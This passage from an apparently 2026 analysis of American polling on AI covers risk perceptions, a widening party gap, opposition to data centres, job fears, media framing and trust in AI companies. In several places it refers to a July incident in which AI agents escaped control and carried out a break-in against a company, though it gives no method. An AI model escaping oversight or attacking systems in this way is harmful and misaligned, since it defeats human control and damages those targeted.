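| The Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | US adults | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
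| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | How fast AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | US adults | Harm against good in daily life | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Voters | Whether AI could escape human control | 62% feared it could |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

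In September, 39% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents called AI's impact negative, and in October, 57% of ABC News respondents called AI bad for society. This does not mean that opinion worsened sharply in three weeks, because half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC News poll picked a side.

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

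### What moved and what did not

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) put a strong headline on a small change. The share of Americans calling AI's impact negative had risen from 36% in August to 39%. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between them was about 4.2 points (3 × √2), and the rise could be chance. The "new high" was the highest figure in a series that began only in March. The August poll was taken after the break-in and the employees' letter, so the comparison can show at most the effect of September's warnings.

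Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives in March and again in September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". However, somebody could become more afraid of rogue AI without expecting it to harm their own daily life.

The Reuters/Ipsos question on losing control is closer to what happened in July. The result, 62%, was about the same as in August 2025, eleven months before the agents got out. This is the best evidence that the break-in did not change opinion much, even on the danger it illustrated.

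The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was, if anything, higher in May than in September. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll on 9–11 May, and AP-NORC found 64% four months later, though the pollsters and methods differ. Support for a slowdown was already high in July 2023, when 72% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted slower development. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options this September, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Pew's series cannot yet be used to check for a change since the summer, because the latest survey that McClain and Park report ended on 28 June.

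Other figures did rise, some of them a lot.

In an AP-NORC survey with the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. The 12-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Democrats accounted for much of it, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Many people had watched data centres go up nearby or read about their demand for electricity and water, though none of the summer's warnings were about the environment.

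*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, in surveys led by Rutgers University. Half said they were worried, including 48% of people who used AI every day. The surveys used a non-probability sample, and the August survey came before the September warnings. People are usually angry at somebody, so the anger figure may reflect views of companies and politicians as much as views of the technology.

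The third change was political. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. With only these two data points, three years apart, it is unclear whether the rise among liberals happened in the summer of 2026.

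A break-in by AI agents may have changed overall opinion so little partly because most people were more worried about humans misusing AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News also found more worry about misuse by people than about AI acting on its own. People who already feared a loss of control may have expected such an incident.

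### A party gap opens

Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every measure in the autumn polls that broke the answers down by party.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | No figure | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (The Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News) | 63% | 58% | 47% |
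| High risk of human extinction (ABC News) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of more economic inequality (ABC News) | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI (ABC News) | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC News) | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Opposed to a data centre in their own community (ABC News) | 81% | 76% | 58% |

This gap seems to be recent. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figure for Democrats was almost the same, but the figure for Republicans was 14 points lower. The president called the warnings a hoax between the two polls, and some of his supporters may have followed him. The change of pollster could also explain part of the drop. The Rutgers surveys suggest that Democrats were once more favorable to AI than Republicans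 were. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

Opposite shifts in the two parties may have largely cancelled out in the national totals during the summer. But most Republicans still wanted stricter regulation and did not want a data centre near them. In the ABC News poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with the president's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

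In the same poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told The Associated Press that anyone in Washington was "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

### Is the worry shallow?

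People who discount the polls can point to how little AI affects votes. Jain found that hardly any of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top issues. The objection is that anyone who really believed AI would probably kill everyone would rank it above the price of petrol, so these voters must not believe it in the way they believe their rent will go up.

The election seemed at first to confirm this. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

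CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a very different impression. In the network's exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Both results can be right, because a list of what drove the vote gives most weight to each person's main reason, while a voter can name any number of major factors. Voters may also not think of a data centre as "AI" when they read a list of issues.

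The 1% figure understates how much Buchanan's respondents cared about AI. When he asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can strongly want a law on an issue that decides hardly any votes, and politicians may be able to meet that demand with little political risk, since few voters seem to want the opposite.

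Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, polls showed that ending it was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. On this view, worry about AI stays theoretical until people feel the effects. Consistent with this, voters in Jain's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which he regards as the two already most exposed to AI. He also thinks anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

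Opinion did turn in the abortion case, but that is a single example, and the July break-in is a partial counterexample. Researchers had warned about this kind of event, and the polls barely moved when it happened. However, the agents attacked a company that most people have never used, and nobody lost a job or savings. An incident that cut off a city's electricity would be a much stronger test of whether the worry is shallow.

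People may also sincerely believe AI is dangerous but rank it low as an election issue because they think they can do nothing about it, particularly if they trust neither party with it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when he talked to The Associated Press about AI. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. British respondents said much the same in 2018. Pollsters do not ask people why they rank AI low, so this explanation is a guess.

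### Data centres

Towns can vote on data centres, though not on whether a laboratory trains its next model. In November, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement affecting data centres and other projects.

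Such contests take place where somebody has already objected to a project or a developer needs consent, so these 41 places do not represent the country. However, national polls also show opposition. In the ABC News poll, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Opposition was higher in rural areas (78%) than in cities (69%). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted on restrictions in the areas that passed them.

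Distrust of AI and the industry was the third most common reason for opposing data centres, at 13%, in an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents explained their views in their own words, and 28% cited the environment, 15% quality of life, including noise, and 10% utility bills. One person said local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre opened.

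By these answers, about one objector in eight was objecting to AI itself, which probably understates the role of concern about AI. People give the reason that comes to mind first, and concern about water may be easier to explain to an interviewer than unease about a technology. Persily thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he warned against calling the complaints about power and water irrational. In the CBS exit polls, voters' views of data centres were also linked with their views of AI.

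Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. He found that telling people that data centres also support satellite navigation and Netflix persuaded few of them. This was another small failure for the deficit model, because participants accepted the information but saw no reason to build more when those services already worked well enough.

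It is less clear that data centres won the election for the Democrats. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have chosen a Democrat for other reasons and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres, and a single survey cannot rule that out. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

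### Jobs and a faster world

Job loss remained one of the most widely shared worries. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in every age, party and income group. Only 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new ones, and 52% saw little or no chance. Hacking was the only danger that more people rated as high, at 73%. The break-in may have raised that figure, but people had known about identity theft and stolen passwords for decades, and the poll has no earlier figure for comparison.

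About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but the environment mattered more to Democrats and competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

Theusch could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and he expected his own job to be among those lost. Younger people worried about jobs they did not have yet. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met union members at the start of their careers who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI would take over. Persily heard similar fears from Stanford students who were skilled programmers.

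Mamo thought most voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about one particular thing AI had done. If he is right, a single incident should not move the polls much, and neither should a company's assurance that it has dealt with the incident.

### How newsrooms told the story

Journalists that autumn covered both the warnings and the polls about them, and they often made the polls sound more dramatic than the results were. CBS News published its September poll under a headline saying that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Salvanto presented the same poll in a video titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans*, which turned respondents' worry that AI would harm people into a prediction. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story under a headline about preventing "disaster", although the poll question had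 been about "serious harm to society".

Reporting on trends had the same fault. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described the rise in Quinnipiac's daily-harm figure before March as an 11% increase. The figure rose 11 percentage points from 44%, which is a 25% increase. In September, when it fell by two points, Quinnipiac led its announcement with the 73% who were concerned about human survival. Pollsters with a flat trend and a striking new number usually put the new number in the headline, so people who read only headlines will get the impression that concern is always rising.

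In Britain, too, a pollster introduced its results as the public's response to the September warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the warnings.

Newsrooms also disagreed about what the elections meant. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, for The Intercept, Mansoor (2026) called the result a revolt against "tech oligarchs" and their heat and water use. Mills wrote in Newsweek that AI had little effect on how people voted. Both could cite real results, since Mansoor was writing about ballot measures on buildings and Mills about the reasons people gave for choosing candidates.

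The Intercept's version is a complete frame, unlike the 2023 extinction statement. It identifies a problem (the buildings and their costs), somebody to blame (the companies) and something to do (vote them down). The September warnings also proposed a remedy, a slowdown, but the people issuing them ran the companies that would have to slow down, so readers had to work out for themselves who was at fault. A few headlines cannot show what most coverage was like. Researchers would have to count the articles, as they did for 2023, to find out whether frames like The Intercept's became common.

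### Did the companies' own alarms cost them trust?

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, with 45% saying none at all and 29% saying not so much. Another 21% said some and 3% said a lot.

One poll taken after the warnings cannot show whether they raised or lowered trust. Polls from the spring suggest that trust was already about this low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported a May survey in which large majorities thought AI companies encouraged AI use to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and make tasks simpler. The questions differ, but these results do not suggest that trust collapsed in September or that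 the companies' candour raised it.

An executive who admits that the product may be dangerous can seem more honest than one who denies it, but the admission also invites people to ask why the company keeps building it, or whether it wants rules that will hurt smaller rivals. Persily thought that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced anxieties that grew out of an older distrust of social media companies. Mamo complained that the executives had predicted mass displacement without explaining what ordinary people stood to gain. Both are experienced observers, but neither had measured the effect of the warnings. Engagious had found in July that a script citing the fears of AI company heads did not move conservatives.

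People largely agreed with the advice to slow down, whatever they thought of those giving it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. These answers would make sense if people took the warnings as an admission, or if they had wanted a slowdown all along and paid little attention to who was asking for it.

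To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to tell one random half of a sample that the head of an AI company had called for a slowdown and the other half that an independent scientist had, then ask both halves about the danger and the company. The answers might well differ by party, given how the conservatives and liberals Engagious studied had reacted.

Sceptics could point to the industry's conduct in the campaign. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025, and its groups supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, suspected that some industry leaders wanted regulation in name only. OpenAI's head had supported the call for a slowdown two months before the vote, so voters who had followed both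 stories could reasonably wonder which one reflected the company's plans.

Few people seemed to think AI companies should police themselves, which is what the president's "constitution" provided for. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting the standards. Yet many Americans did not expect the government to regulate AI well. In the CBS News survey in May, two-thirds had doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, and 67% of AP-NORC's respondents disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.
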